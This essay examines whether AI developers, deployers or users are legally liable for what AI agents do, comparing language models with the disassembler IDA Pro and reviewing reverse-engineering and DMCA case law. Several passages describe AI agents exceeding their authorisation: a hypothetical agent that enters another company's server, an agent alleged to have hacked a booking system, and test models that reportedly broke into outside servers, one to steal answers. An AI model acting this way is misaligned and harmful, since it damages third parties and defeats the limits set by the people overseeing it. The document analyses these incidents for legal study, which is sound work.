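# Is an AI Model a Tool Like IDA Pro? Legal Responsibility for What Language Models Do

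## Disassemblers, language-model agents and the legal terms

IDA Pro is a program for examining other programs. Security researchers use it to study viruses and find flaws that need repair, attackers use it to find flaws they can exploit, and its maker is not responsible for what either group does with it. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, code or commands in response to input, now do some of the same work and much else. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the makers of these models are in the same position as IDA's maker. One side regards a model as another piece of software that people put to good or bad use, while the other points to models that carry out long series of steps nobody specified. Much of the disagreement depends on what each kind of software does when it runs, and on whose machine it runs.

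### What a disassembler does

Programmers write software in languages such as C++, and a compiler turns that source code into machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. Buyers of commercial software usually receive only the machine code. A disassembler, as O'Reilly's *The What of Disassembly* explains, translates machine code into assembly language, which represents each processor instruction as a readable line. IDA Pro does this, and it also works as a decompiler, which produces something close to the high-level code the programmer wrote.

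On an ordinary PC processor, the five bytes 83 F8 05 75 0A encode two instructions. The first compares the number held in a slot called eax with 5, and the second skips ahead ten bytes if the two differ. A disassembler displays the first as "cmp eax, 5" and the second as a conditional jump. A decompiler would show something like "if (x == 5)". The bytes don't record why the programmer chose 5. It might be a limit on password attempts or the number of items in a menu, and the analyst finds out by reading the surrounding code and tracing where the number in eax comes from.

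IDA stands for Interactive Disassembler. The *Overview* in the documentation from Hex-Rays, the company that develops IDA, says that the program analyses a file automatically when it loads and keeps working in the background whenever the analyst is not issuing a command. It flags suspicious instructions and highlights references it could not resolve. The analyst then guides it, for instance by marking a block of data as instructions. Hex-Rays presents this interaction as the product's key feature, saying that fully automatic analysis of a complex program would miss important context.

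IDA can do more than passively display a program. Hex-Rays' *Understand what a binary does* lists a debugger, which runs the program under study one step at a time, on the analyst's own machine or a remote one. It also lists a version with no screen interface, which a company can use to process a thousand files in a batch. In both cases, though, a person has decided in advance, either directly or by writing a script, what IDA does next.

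IDA can do this work without a network connection, and Hex-Rays markets it for laboratories that keep their machines offline. Hex-Rays' *Does an IDA Pro Essential license connect to your cloud server* lists two occasions when IDA contacts another computer if the customer is not using a cloud decompiler. One is a weekly check for new versions, which the user can switch off. The other is a query to Lumina, a shared database of information about known functions, which IDA consults automatically only if the user has enabled it. According to Hex-Rays, IDA looks up a function in Lumina by sending a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the function.

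### Three ways of using a language model

An LLM operates on tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the basic operation. Software converts the prompt, meaning all the text supplied to the model, into tokens. The model then generates a new sequence of tokens, and software converts that sequence back into text. Every use of an LLM repeats this operation, but where the text goes afterwards varies.

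In the simplest use, an analyst pastes the comparison with five and the surrounding code into a chat window, asks what the comparison does, and reads the model's answer. Even here the model goes further than a disassembler in one respect. Its answer, "this limits password attempts", is a conclusion about the code, right or wrong, while IDA would display the instructions and leave the analyst to interpret them.

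At the second level the text is code, and a person decides whether to run it. JetBrains' *AI Assistant 2026.2 Help*, the manual for an assistant built into a family of programming tools, describes a model that generates code or terminal commands and suggests file edits, which the programmer can review. If the analyst asks for a script that tries a thousand passwords against a login page, the model may well write one, but the page receives no passwords until somebody runs the script.

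At the third level, software runs the commands without waiting for a person to copy them across. Engineers call such a system an AI agent. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is any function that the surrounding software, called the harness, makes available to the model, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. Anthropic's programming agent consists of a harness called Claude Code and a model called Claude.

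Bolin sets out the loop for Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, with the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a file called README.md:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent has permission to do, the current folder, and the user's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. In the example, the model requests a command that prints the contents of README.md.
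3. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the lengthened prompt to the model again.
4. The cycle continues until the model returns a message with no further request in it, such as a note that the diagram is in place.

The user typed a one-sentence request but none of the commands. According to Bolin, a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. In a similar example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic advises users to delegate as they would to a capable colleague, without specifying which files to read or which commands to run.

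How closely a person supervises all this depends on a setting. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve every file edit and shell command, which brings the third level close to the second. In Auto mode, the user gets far fewer of these requests, because an automatic filter, known as a classifier, checks most of what the agent is about to do and stops anything that looks dangerous. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in Auto mode, so a user who accepts the defaults does not approve each command but can interrupt at any moment.

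The controls also have gaps. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but it cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. When a session grows long, the harness summarizes the conversation. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost, and tells users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. A lost instruction could be one to stay away from a particular server. In Codex, the sandbox (a set of limits on which files and networks a command can reach) covers only the shell tool that OpenAI supplies, so tools from other sources must enforce their own limits.

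Analysts can now also use disassemblers and agents together. IDA 9.5, which Hex-Rays released in October 2026, includes an official connector for agents. Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib* lists Claude Code and Codex among the agents the connector works with. Through the connector, a model can read what IDA has extracted from a program, then rename and annotate the parts. Alternatively, the agent can write a Python script, run it against the program and read the output. IDA still does the translating, but the model may make the inference about the number five, and the analyst may see only the result.

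### Software on the buyer's machine and software on the developer's

The more expensive editions of IDA Pro, including their decompilers, run entirely on the customer's computer. When the optional connections are off, Hex-Rays cannot see the files a customer opens or intervene.

In an agent built on a commercial LLM, the harness usually runs on the user's machine, where it reads files and executes commands, while the model runs on servers belonging to the developer or another host. Each turn of the agent's loop therefore passes through those servers. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server arranges the opening parts of the prompt and controls the content of the system message, the highest-priority instruction. A host can also alter the model, refuse a request or close an account while a customer's project is under way. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practising lawyers' guide to criminal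 liability, counts this combination of control and visibility among the features that distinguish a company hosting a model from one that only created it. But OpenAI lets some customers choose "zero data retention", under which it does not store their data and so could not later read what an agent had done.

Hosting, however, does not separate language models from disassemblers. The cheaper editions of IDA come with cloud-based decompilers, which run on a remote server. And some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. According to InfoQ (2026), the Codex harness works with locally hosted open models as well as with OpenAI's own. The developer of a locally hosted model cannot watch it, just as Hex-Rays cannot watch an offline copy of IDA. Cloud versions of coding agents, by contrast, execute even the commands on machines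 that the vendor provides.

### Who can answer for a wrong, and on what ground

Courts impose liability on persons, which in law include companies but not software. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* that AI cannot currently be liable itself, and that responsibility has to rest with a human or another legal entity behind it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, raises the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the concern behind this idea, that "liability gaps" could leave nobody responsible for a harm, and the Commission's concession that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant the change. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, called a shopping assistant made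 by the company Perplexity "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The dispute is therefore about which people or companies are responsible for what a model does.

There are usually three candidates for legal responsibility: the developer who builds the model, the deployer who puts it into service, and the user who gives it a task. When a bank builds another company's model into its customer-service chatbot, the model company is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the bank's customer is the user. A laboratory that tests its own model by giving it a task is all three.

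The words "operator" and "agent" also need care. The operator is the person the law treats as performing the act when software runs, and that can be any of the three. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used the word in this sense when it summed up the Perplexity ruling as saying that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Just Security instead uses "operator" for a company that both creates and hosts a model. The word "agent" is more confusing. An AI agent is the loop of model and tools described above, while an agent in law is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and to bind them, as an auctioneer binds the owner of a painting being sold.

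Whether a developer, deployer or user is liable depends on their connection to the wrong and on how much fault the law requires. In the table below, the first three terms describe the connection and the other four describe the fault.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a cutting torch |
|---|---|---|
| Direct liability | A person commits the wrong | A burglar cuts open a safe |
| Secondary liability | A person helps or induces someone else to commit it | A friend lends the burglar the torch so that she can open the safe |
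| Vicarious liability | A person answers for another's wrong because of their relationship, without personal fault | A demolition firm pays after its employee, on the job, carelessly cuts a neighbour's pipe |
| Intent | A person means to bring about the result | A worker sets fire to a rival's shed on purpose |
| Recklessness | A person knowingly runs a serious and unjustified risk | A worker sees straw beside the cut, knows it may catch fire, and carries on |
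| Negligence | A person fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk | A worker never checks for straw, though a careful one would have |
| Strict liability | A person is liable without proof of carelessness or intent | A torch leaves the factory with a cracked valve despite careful inspection, and the manufacturer pays the customer it burns |

The two sets of terms interact, and in criminal law the interaction favours toolmakers. A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. Just Security explains that the person who commits the act usually needs only to have acted knowingly, which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if not of the law against it. Deliberately avoiding those facts can count as knowing them. A helper is guilty only if they take an active step to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed.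 A shop that sells cutting torches, knowing in a general way that some buyers are burglars, does not meet that standard. A prosecutor's case against a toolmaker therefore becomes much harder once the court classes the maker as a helper and someone else as the person who committed the act.

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and asks for money or a court order to stop the conduct. One act can lead to both, so the burglar may go to prison and also owe the owner for the safe. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal statute against hacking, allows both kinds of case, so a company whose computers were hacked may sue whether or not a prosecutor acts.

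Negligence and strict liability are mostly civil standards; crimes that require no guilty mind exist but are rare. It is still undecided which of the two standards should govern harm from AI. Lior reports that most such claims settle before a judge rules on them, and scholars remain divided over whether companies should pay only when they have acted unreasonably (negligence) or however careful they were (strict liability).

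## The argument that a language model is software like a disassembler, and the argument against it

People who compare a language model with IDA Pro usually want to argue that the model's developer should not be liable when a customer uses the model to plan a break-in, just as Hex-Rays is not liable when a customer uses IDA that way. How well the comparison works depends on what the customer asked the software to do, and on whether there was a customer at all. Four cases involving the same home router show how this varies.

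1. A router manufacturer hires a security analyst to look for flaws in its product. She opens the router's built-in software in IDA Pro, reads the instructions on the screen, and works out that the limit on password attempts resets whenever the router restarts.
2. She pastes the same code into a chat window and asks a language model what it does. The model answers that the limit resets on a restart, and she decides what to do with the answer.
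3. She connects an AI agent to the router and tells it to test the router for weaknesses. The manufacturer has permitted tests on the router and nothing else. The agent finds a password stored in the router, uses it to log in to a server that belongs to another company, and copies some files. The analyst's instruction did not mention the server.
4. The developer of the model wants to measure how good it is at finding flaws. Its staff connect a test agent to the router in their own laboratory, and the agent logs in to the same server in the same way. No customer is involved.

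Nobody has broken into anything in cases 1 and 2, although the findings could help someone do so. In cases 3 and 4, the server's owner has a grievance and will want to know whom to sue.

### The tool argument

On one view, the law already has everything it needs to deal with all four cases. The argument for this has four premises:

- **T1.** A model runs only when someone runs it.
- **T2.** A model is not a person, and has no intent or duty in law.
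- **T3.** Acts that someone performs with a tool belong to whoever operates it.
- **T4.** The maker of a general-purpose tool does not answer for its users' misuse.

T1 and T2 imply that the model itself is not responsible, T3 that the operator is, and T4 that the maker is not. If all four are true, language models need no new rule.

T1 is mostly a matter of engineering. Between uses, a model is a file of numbers in storage. An agent may take hundreds of steps after one request, or start work every night on a timer, but a person typed the request or set the timer. We know from this how a run begins, but not who chose what happened during it.

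T2 describes the law as it stands. In August 2026 TechCrunch asked lawyers who specialise in hacking cases whether an AI agent could count as a person for the purpose of proving intent. Ahmed Ghappour, who has litigated such cases for years, said it could not, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), a Chinese report of the article. In his view, the models are the company's tool and are not like its employees. Ilia Kolochenko of the security company ImmuniWeb made the same point to The Register, saying that the law does not currently recognise "AI did it" as an excuse.

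For T3, the tool argument can draw on criminal law's traditional focus on the person operating a technology, which Just Security explains. Someone who commits a crime with a chatbot's help is as guilty as someone who commits it alone, just as they would be with a human accomplice. With an agent, though, it may be unclear who the operator is. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant favours treating the user as the operator, but that assistant carried out tasks for its users, whereas the analyst in case 3 never asked for anything from the server.

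T4 is the premise that matters most to developers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard defended it in April 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Howard compared language models with web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose developers cannot guarantee that nobody will use them to do harm. He argued that if the law made the creators of such general tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create them. He wanted governments to instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. At the time, most people used language models through a chat window, as in case 2.

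American officials have said similar things about other software. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told an audience from the digital-asset industry that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent, should not be held responsible" when other people misuse them. According to Just Security, prosecutors would probably treat AI developers the same way, because Galeotti also called the law "technology neutral". Pearson reports in *Whodunit?*, a comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, that a federal court in California made a similar remark in 2024 in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software. The court said that a vendor would not be liable if a customer deliberately manipulated its software to discriminate. It did not need to decide that point, and it also held that Workday could be liable for discrimination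 by its own hiring tools.

Howard, Galeotti and the court were all talking about people who put software to a harmful use. The analyst in case 3 asked for a lawful test of a router, and the agent broke into another company. If a cutting torch explodes while a careful welder is using it, the welder has not misused it, so a rule that excuses toolmakers from responsibility for their customers' misuse does not excuse the manufacturer. T4 therefore does not apply to case 3 unless the analyst misused the agent, for instance by giving it unnecessary internet access.

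Other writers compare models with tools made for attacking computers. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe cites Metasploit (a collection of ready-made attacks), Kali Linux (an operating system that comes with hacking tools installed) and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it crashes). Saxe argues that each of these alarmed people at first, but that the view that defenders would benefit prevailed each time, and was correct. Saxe is discussing whether the public should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is a separate question from who is liable when something goes wrong. A shop may lawfully sell a crowbar even though a burglar who uses it is liable for the damage.

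Fortune (2025) raised the question of responsibility after a man used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion of a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel, and asked whether AI was inherently more dangerous than a Google search or ordinary video-editing software. There, as in case 2, the model supplied information and a person carried out the act. The comparison with a search engine fits much less well when the software can itself act on the information.

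### The contrary argument

Something like case 3 may already have happened on a small scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a user in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. It seems odd to call the user a hacker, and the argument against the tool view tries to explain why:

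- **A1.** An agent chooses steps that nobody chose for it.
- **A2.** Neither the user nor the developer can predict those steps.
- **A3.** Responsibility based on fault requires control, foresight or intent.

The user is then not at fault, and responsibility either moves to the developer or falls on no one.

A1 describes a real difference between IDA and an agent. IDA's disassembler displays the same instructions every time it is given the same bytes and settings. *I still care about the code*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a compiler's output as repeatable and predictable, but calls language models "inferrers". They have to infer because requests leave things out. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of telling a model to "fix the authentication bug", which does not specify which authentication system the programmer means,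 what would count as fixed, or which security properties the repair must preserve. The model fills in these details, with some probability of matching what the programmer meant.

A more precise request can still leave choices open. Trail of Bits also considers a request to translate a one-line function that adds one to a number from C into Python. On most computers, the largest number an ordinary C integer can hold is 2,147,483,647, and the C standard does not define what happens if a program adds one to that. Python's integers have no such limit. A translation could reproduce the limit or drop it, and the programmer has not said which.

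A request to an agent leaves actions unspecified as well as text. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) compares agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher would have refused. OpenAI was testing a model's hacking ability, and the model broke into another company's servers to steal the solutions. The next prompt can forbid stealing the answers, but "goals are always underspecified", so there will be some other route that nobody thought to forbid. Our analyst could likewise tell her agent to stay off the server in case 3, but only if she knew that the server existed.

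One legal analysis shows how much depends on A1. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson concluded that holding developers liable for what their models produce would not be easy. The First Amendment probably protects much of that output as speech. If a terrorist group used a model to recruit members, a plaintiff would also struggle to show that the developer knew of that specific use, and the developer could argue that the group had broken the causal link to the harm by bypassing the model's safeguards. But Henderson explicitly assumed that models "do not take autonomous actions in the world". His analysis therefore covers case 2 but not case 3, where the agent copied files from a server. Copying files is hard to describe as speech, and no user bypassed any safeguard.

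A2 is weaker, because "predict" can mean two things. Just Security distinguishes unpredictable outputs, where a model responds differently to the same input, from unexpected behaviour or abilities that surprise even the model's creators. Pearson stresses that the creators do not fully understand how their models work. These points support the claim that nobody could have named in advance the server that the agent would enter in case 3, but they don't show that nobody could have foreseen an agent entering *some* server. We don't excuse someone for throwing bricks off a roof just because they can't say whom the bricks will hit. Kolochenko calls powerful models "unpredictable by design", but in the same interview he says that agents doing security tests will almost certainly "go rogue" if the safeguards are inadequate. He concludes that a company using such an agent is fully liable for the damage,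 even if another company built the model.

As for A3, Just Security shows how the mental element of crimes could protect everyone involved. A developer who could not tell what its model would do arguably did not act knowingly. To be guilty, a helper must have acted with purpose, which is hard to prove against the maker of a product with so many legitimate uses. The result could be "real victims and real damage, but no obvious person to punish". Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by autonomous robots, according to GenAI Works' *The Law Wasn’t Built for Robots, But They’re Breaking It Anyway*. The gap is mainly in criminal law, because negligence and strict liability do not depend on intent.

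The three premises do not show that the developer should pay. If the developer could not predict the agent's steps either, A3 excuses both the developer and the user. Those who want to shift responsibility to developers need another reason, and two proposals give different ones.

Pearson would protect users who were merely careless and put liability on the company that developed the model or, if different, the company that marketed it. The marketing company put the technology in the hands of people who do not understand it, and could prevent harm most cheaply by teaching them to use it. Users would still be liable for intentional or reckless wrongs. They would lose their protection for carelessness if they had expertise in AI, if the same model had done something similar under their supervision before, or if they had chosen a model obviously designed to be dangerous. So the man who wanted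 a place in the fitness class would probably keep the protection. The router analyst would lose it if her agent had gone onto someone else's server on an earlier job.

The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes instead that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. This would abandon part of T2 but keep a stricter version of T3, because the company running the model would be liable, not the one that built it. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, for example, Google would be liable for what Kimi did. The proposal therefore doesn't need A2 or A3. Its weakness is that courts have no settled way to decide whether software intended something.

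### When the developer runs the model

Under T3 the user of a tool is responsible for what is done with it, and under T4 the maker is not responsible for what other people do with it. The two are easily treated as a single idea because most disputes about tools involve a maker and a separate operator. In case 4 the developer was both. Its own staff started the agent, connected it to the router and decided how to isolate the laboratory, so by T3 the developer is responsible for the break-in. T4 does not excuse the developer, because nobody else was using the agent. Similarly, if employees of Hex-Rays used IDA in the course of breaking into a server, it would be no defence that their company made IDA.

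Calling the model only a tool therefore hurts the developer in case 4, because it rules out blaming the model and leaves only the people who were using it. Ghappour's remark has this effect because the question was about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unreleased models had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. Taggart Tech's *Shiny, Sharp Objects* (2026) takes a similar view of OpenAI's incident. It treats a rogue model as another kind of malware sample and suggests that OpenAI's "highly isolated" laboratory was not very isolated. If a virus escaped from a security company's laboratory, people would ask the company about its network and would care little about how autonomous the virus was.

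The comparison with IDA Pro describes a model reasonably well in some respects, but it only sometimes gives the developer a defence. As a description, it means that a model is software that people run and that has no legal standing of its own. One can accept this and still think that the developer should pay. One can also accept it and agree with A1 and A2, as ekr (2026) does in a draft on AI security policy, which calls models "a powerful dual-use cybersecurity tool" and also warns that they can misbehave and do serious damage without any attacker's involvement. To work as a defence, the comparison also requires that someone other than the developer operated the model and that this person misused it. A developer can often show both when a criminal asks its chatbot for help. In case 3 it may be able to show only the first, and in case 4 it can show neither.

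The contrary argument also helps different parties in different cases. In case 3, the agent's independence helps the analyst and may help the server's owner make a claim against the developer. In case 4, the developer benefits from saying that nobody chose or foresaw the break-in. The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, accuses the large AI companies of hiding behind a supposed responsibility gap, which removes the intent that a prosecutor usually has to prove. mortoray argues that the intrusions were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices, and that this is enough to establish intent. Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* expresses surprise at how many people think something obviously illegal becomes a grey area when a highly valued AI company does it.

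A developer can consistently say that the model is a tool in both case 3 and case 4, instead of blaming the user in case 3 and pleading the model's independence in case 4. On this account, the analyst was operating the tool in case 3, and the developer's own staff had an accident with it in case 4. Someone who accidentally burns down a shed with a cutting torch is responsible for the fire without being an arsonist. A developer that takes this position gives up the claim that nobody is responsible, and the dispute shifts to its state of mind and the precautions it took.

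There is little authority on those questions so far. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) found no cases on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because the attacks were autonomous and there is no evidence that the companies designed the models to hack into other networks. Another firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), points to a part of the CFAA that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. In the firm's view, a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could be liable under that part. This matters for case 4, because a developer that wants to measure how well a model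 can attack a router has a reason to switch off the training or filters that would make it refuse. According to the security blog rud.is, it is an open question whether "the model did it" would protect the people who set up and launched such a test, and a test case is needed. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI is already facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, which may provide a civil test case.

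## What the reverse-engineering cases decided

Companies that object to disassembly have usually sued the people who did it. In the leading American cases, the defendant is a competitor that took a program apart or a group that built something from what it learned, not the company that sold the disassembler. These cases are good evidence of what IDA's customers may legally do. Premise T4 concerns whether Hex-Rays is legally responsible for what those customers do, and evidence on that has to come from a smaller set of cases against the makers of other tools.

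Plaintiffs in reverse-engineering cases usually claim copyright infringement, because disassembling a program requires copying it. Loading the program into the computer's memory makes one copy, and the disassembler's output is another copy in a different form. American law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work, with an exception for fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the work.

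### Disassembly as fair use

Accolade, an independent maker of computer games, wanted to sell cartridges for Sega's Genesis console. It decided against a licence because Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Instead it bought a console and three Sega cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console, and printed the resulting code. Its engineers compared the three programs to work out what a cartridge needed to do to run, and wrote a manual of those requirements. Accolade then used the manual to make its own games. These were at least 500,000 bytes long, and the only Sega code in them was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, without which the newest Genesis would not run a cartridge.

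Sega sued Accolade and won an order that barred Accolade from disassembling Sega's code or selling games developed that way. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) held that disassembly is fair use if it is the only way to reach the parts of a program that copyright does not protect, and if the person has a legitimate reason for reaching them. Copyright protects a programmer's way of expressing an idea but not the idea itself or the program's function. Because people cannot read machine code, an owner who could forbid disassembly would have a monopoly over how the program works, which only a patent can give.

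Disassembly can still infringe under this rule. Reinhardt held that a copy can infringe even if it is only a step towards a product that contains none of the copied code, so the defence depends on why the user made the copy. The decompiler's maker played no part in the case. The court noted in a footnote that disassemblers are commercially available and widely used in the software industry, but nobody had asked it whether selling them was lawful.

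Eight years later the Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to Connectix, which sold a program for playing Sony PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Its engineers copied the BIOS, the built-in software that operates the console, and ran it on simulated hardware while using a debugger to observe the signals it sent. When that was not enough, they disassembled parts of it. Sony objected that they could have made fewer copies by disassembling the whole BIOS at the start. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.*, Judge Canby (2000) assumed they could have but still found the copying fair. He held that the test was whether the method was necessary, not how many times the engineers used it.

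One of those engineers, Aaron Giles, had written a disassembler and tested it on a copy of the BIOS that he downloaded from the internet. This is the closest the fair-use cases come to putting a disassembler's author in court, but Sony's complaint was about copying the BIOS, and Canby mentions the disassembler only in recounting the facts.

### Where the code came from and what the user had promised

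Fair use does not protect someone who got the code improperly. Nintendo's game console contained a program called 10NES, which rejected any cartridge that failed to send the right signal. Atari Games first monitored the signals between the chips, then peeled the chips layer by layer and read them under a microscope, but still could not reproduce the program. In 1988 its lawyer asked the Copyright Office for the copy Nintendo had deposited there, falsely stating that Atari was the defendant in a lawsuit over the program. Atari used the deposited code to correct the errors in its own transcription.

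Judge Rader (1992), in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, treated Atari's two sources for Nintendo's program differently. Atari could peel and disassemble chips that it rightfully possessed, but its copy from the Copyright Office was unauthorised, and fair use requires an authorised copy. Atari's finished program also included instructions that it did not need for unlocking the console, among them equivalents of some that Nintendo had deleted from its own program in 1987. Rader took this as a sign of copying and left the order against Atari in place.

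A user can also give up the right to reverse engineer by contract. The Federal Circuit decided *Bowers v. Baystate* in January 2003. Bowers, a lone developer, had sold his software with a shrink-wrap licence, one that comes in the package, which prohibited reverse engineering. According to WilmerHale's *Shrink-Wrap Licenses and Reverse Engineering*, the court held that he could enforce the clause under Massachusetts law. Rader wrote this opinion too. The two results are compatible because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and Bowers also had a claim for breach of contract. DWW's *reverse engineering clause upheld for shrinkwrap agreements* reports that the trial ended in an award of about $5.27 million. The Federal Circuit reversed the part that concerned a patent, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

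Judge Dyk dissented on this point. Mondaq's *federal circuit reaffirms copyright does not preempt contract claim* quotes his concern that state law could "extensively undermine" the federal rules. If every package contains the same clause, the right to disassemble has no practical effect. Many scholars agreed with him, but *Fostering the Business of Innovation*, a law review article that defends the ruling, notes that courts have followed the ruling anyway.

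Blizzard, a games publisher, ran a free service called Battle.net that let its customers play each other online. Volunteers who were unhappy with the service wrote a substitute, bnetd, and had to reverse-engineer Blizzard's software so that the games would connect to it. Three of them had clicked "I Agree" under terms that banned reverse engineering and disassembly. In *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005), Judge Smith of the Eighth Circuit enforced the ban against them. In support, he quoted Dyk's view, in dissent, that people may contract away fair use "if the contract is freely negotiated". Blizzard's terms don't meet that condition very well, since a customer could only accept them or return the game.

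The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite result in 1988, in a case against a company called Quaid. It refused to enforce a ban on disassembly because the Louisiana statute that authorised such bans conflicted with federal copyright law. An analyst's position may therefore depend on which court hears the case. These rulings do not apply to the company that sold the disassembler, because a licence binds only the people who accept it. The bnetd developers used ready-made programs such as tcpdump, which records network traffic, and Blizzard did not sue their makers.

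### Cases against the makers of tools

The Quaid case matters more for what it decided about toolmakers. Vault sold floppy disks with a small physical mark, called a "fingerprint", and a program that stopped the software on the disk from running unless the original disk was in the drive. Quaid sold a product with a feature called RAMKEY, which made the computer behave as if the fingerprint were present, so customers could make any number of working copies. Vault sued for $100 million.

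In *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software, Ltd*, Quaid admitted knowing that customers used RAMKEY to make unlawful copies, and its owner testified that the feature's only purpose was to duplicate copy-protected software. Judge Reavley (1988) still ruled for Quaid, applying the Supreme Court's test for video recorders in *Sony v. Universal*, under which selling a product is not contributory infringement if the product is capable of substantial lawful use. Copyright law lets the owner of a program make a backup, and RAMKEY made backups that would still work if the original disk was destroyed. This is the strongest support for T4 in the reverse-engineering cases, because the maker knew about the misuse and was still not liable.

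Reavley asked only whether RAMKEY itself had a lawful use. Quaid's disk also copied unprotected software and helped to test new programs, but Vault did not object to those functions, so Quaid could not rely on them. A maker may therefore have to defend a challenged feature on its own, even if the product's other functions are lawful.

Ten years later Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which made some tools unlawful whatever their buyers do with them. It protects what it calls technological measures, such as encryption or a check for a valid serial number. Section 1201(a)(1) of the copyright code forbids people to circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids them to make, sell or otherwise supply a technology, product or service for doing so. The text, which Open Casebook's *Reverse Engineering* reprints, contains three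 tests:

- **Design:** the tool's primary purpose, as designed or produced, is circumvention.
- **Use:** the tool has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
- **Marketing:** the supplier, or someone working with the supplier, knowingly markets the tool for circumvention.

A tool is unlawful if it meets any one of the three tests. RAMKEY would probably meet the first, given what its owner said about its purpose. Its use for making backups, which protected Quaid from liability in 1988, would not be a defense. The DMCA leaves the older rules on contributory infringement unchanged, so a toolmaker now has to comply with both. Section 1201(b) applies the same tests to tools that defeat limits on copying rather than access.

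The first criminal trial under the DMCA was of ElcomSoft, a Russian company that sold a program for removing restrictions from Adobe's electronic books so that buyers could copy or print them. In 2001 the FBI arrested one of its programmers, Dmitry Sklyarov, after he gave a talk on the subject in Las Vegas. ElcomSoft argued that its customers might only want to make fair use of books they had bought. In May 2002 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, ruling that Congress had banned the tool itself and not just its use for infringement. But a conviction requires proof that the defendant broke the law wilfully, and in December the jury acquitted the company. The foreman told reporters that the jurors considered the product illegal but did not think ElcomSoft had meant to break the law. The acquittal therefore helps other toolmakers only in criminal cases where they can show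 a similar lack of intent.

The defendant in *Universal v. Corley* (2001) had distributed a tool that others wrote. Eric Corley published a hackers' magazine, and its website carried copies of DeCSS, a program that decrypts films on DVDs. A Norwegian teenager and others had created DeCSS after reverse-engineering a DVD player. Eight film studios sued Corley under section 1201(a)(2), and he argued that computer code is speech. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but held that Congress may regulate what it does when it runs. The court upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or link to it.

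Blizzard used the same provision against bnetd. For most of its games, each genuine copy came with a serial number called a CD key, and Battle.net checked that the key was valid and that nobody else was using it. Blizzard kept its method of checking secret, so bnetd's developers could hardly have copied it. Their server accepted every key, which let people play pirated copies. Smith found that the developers had designed bnetd to circumvent Blizzard's controls and that it had little other purpose.

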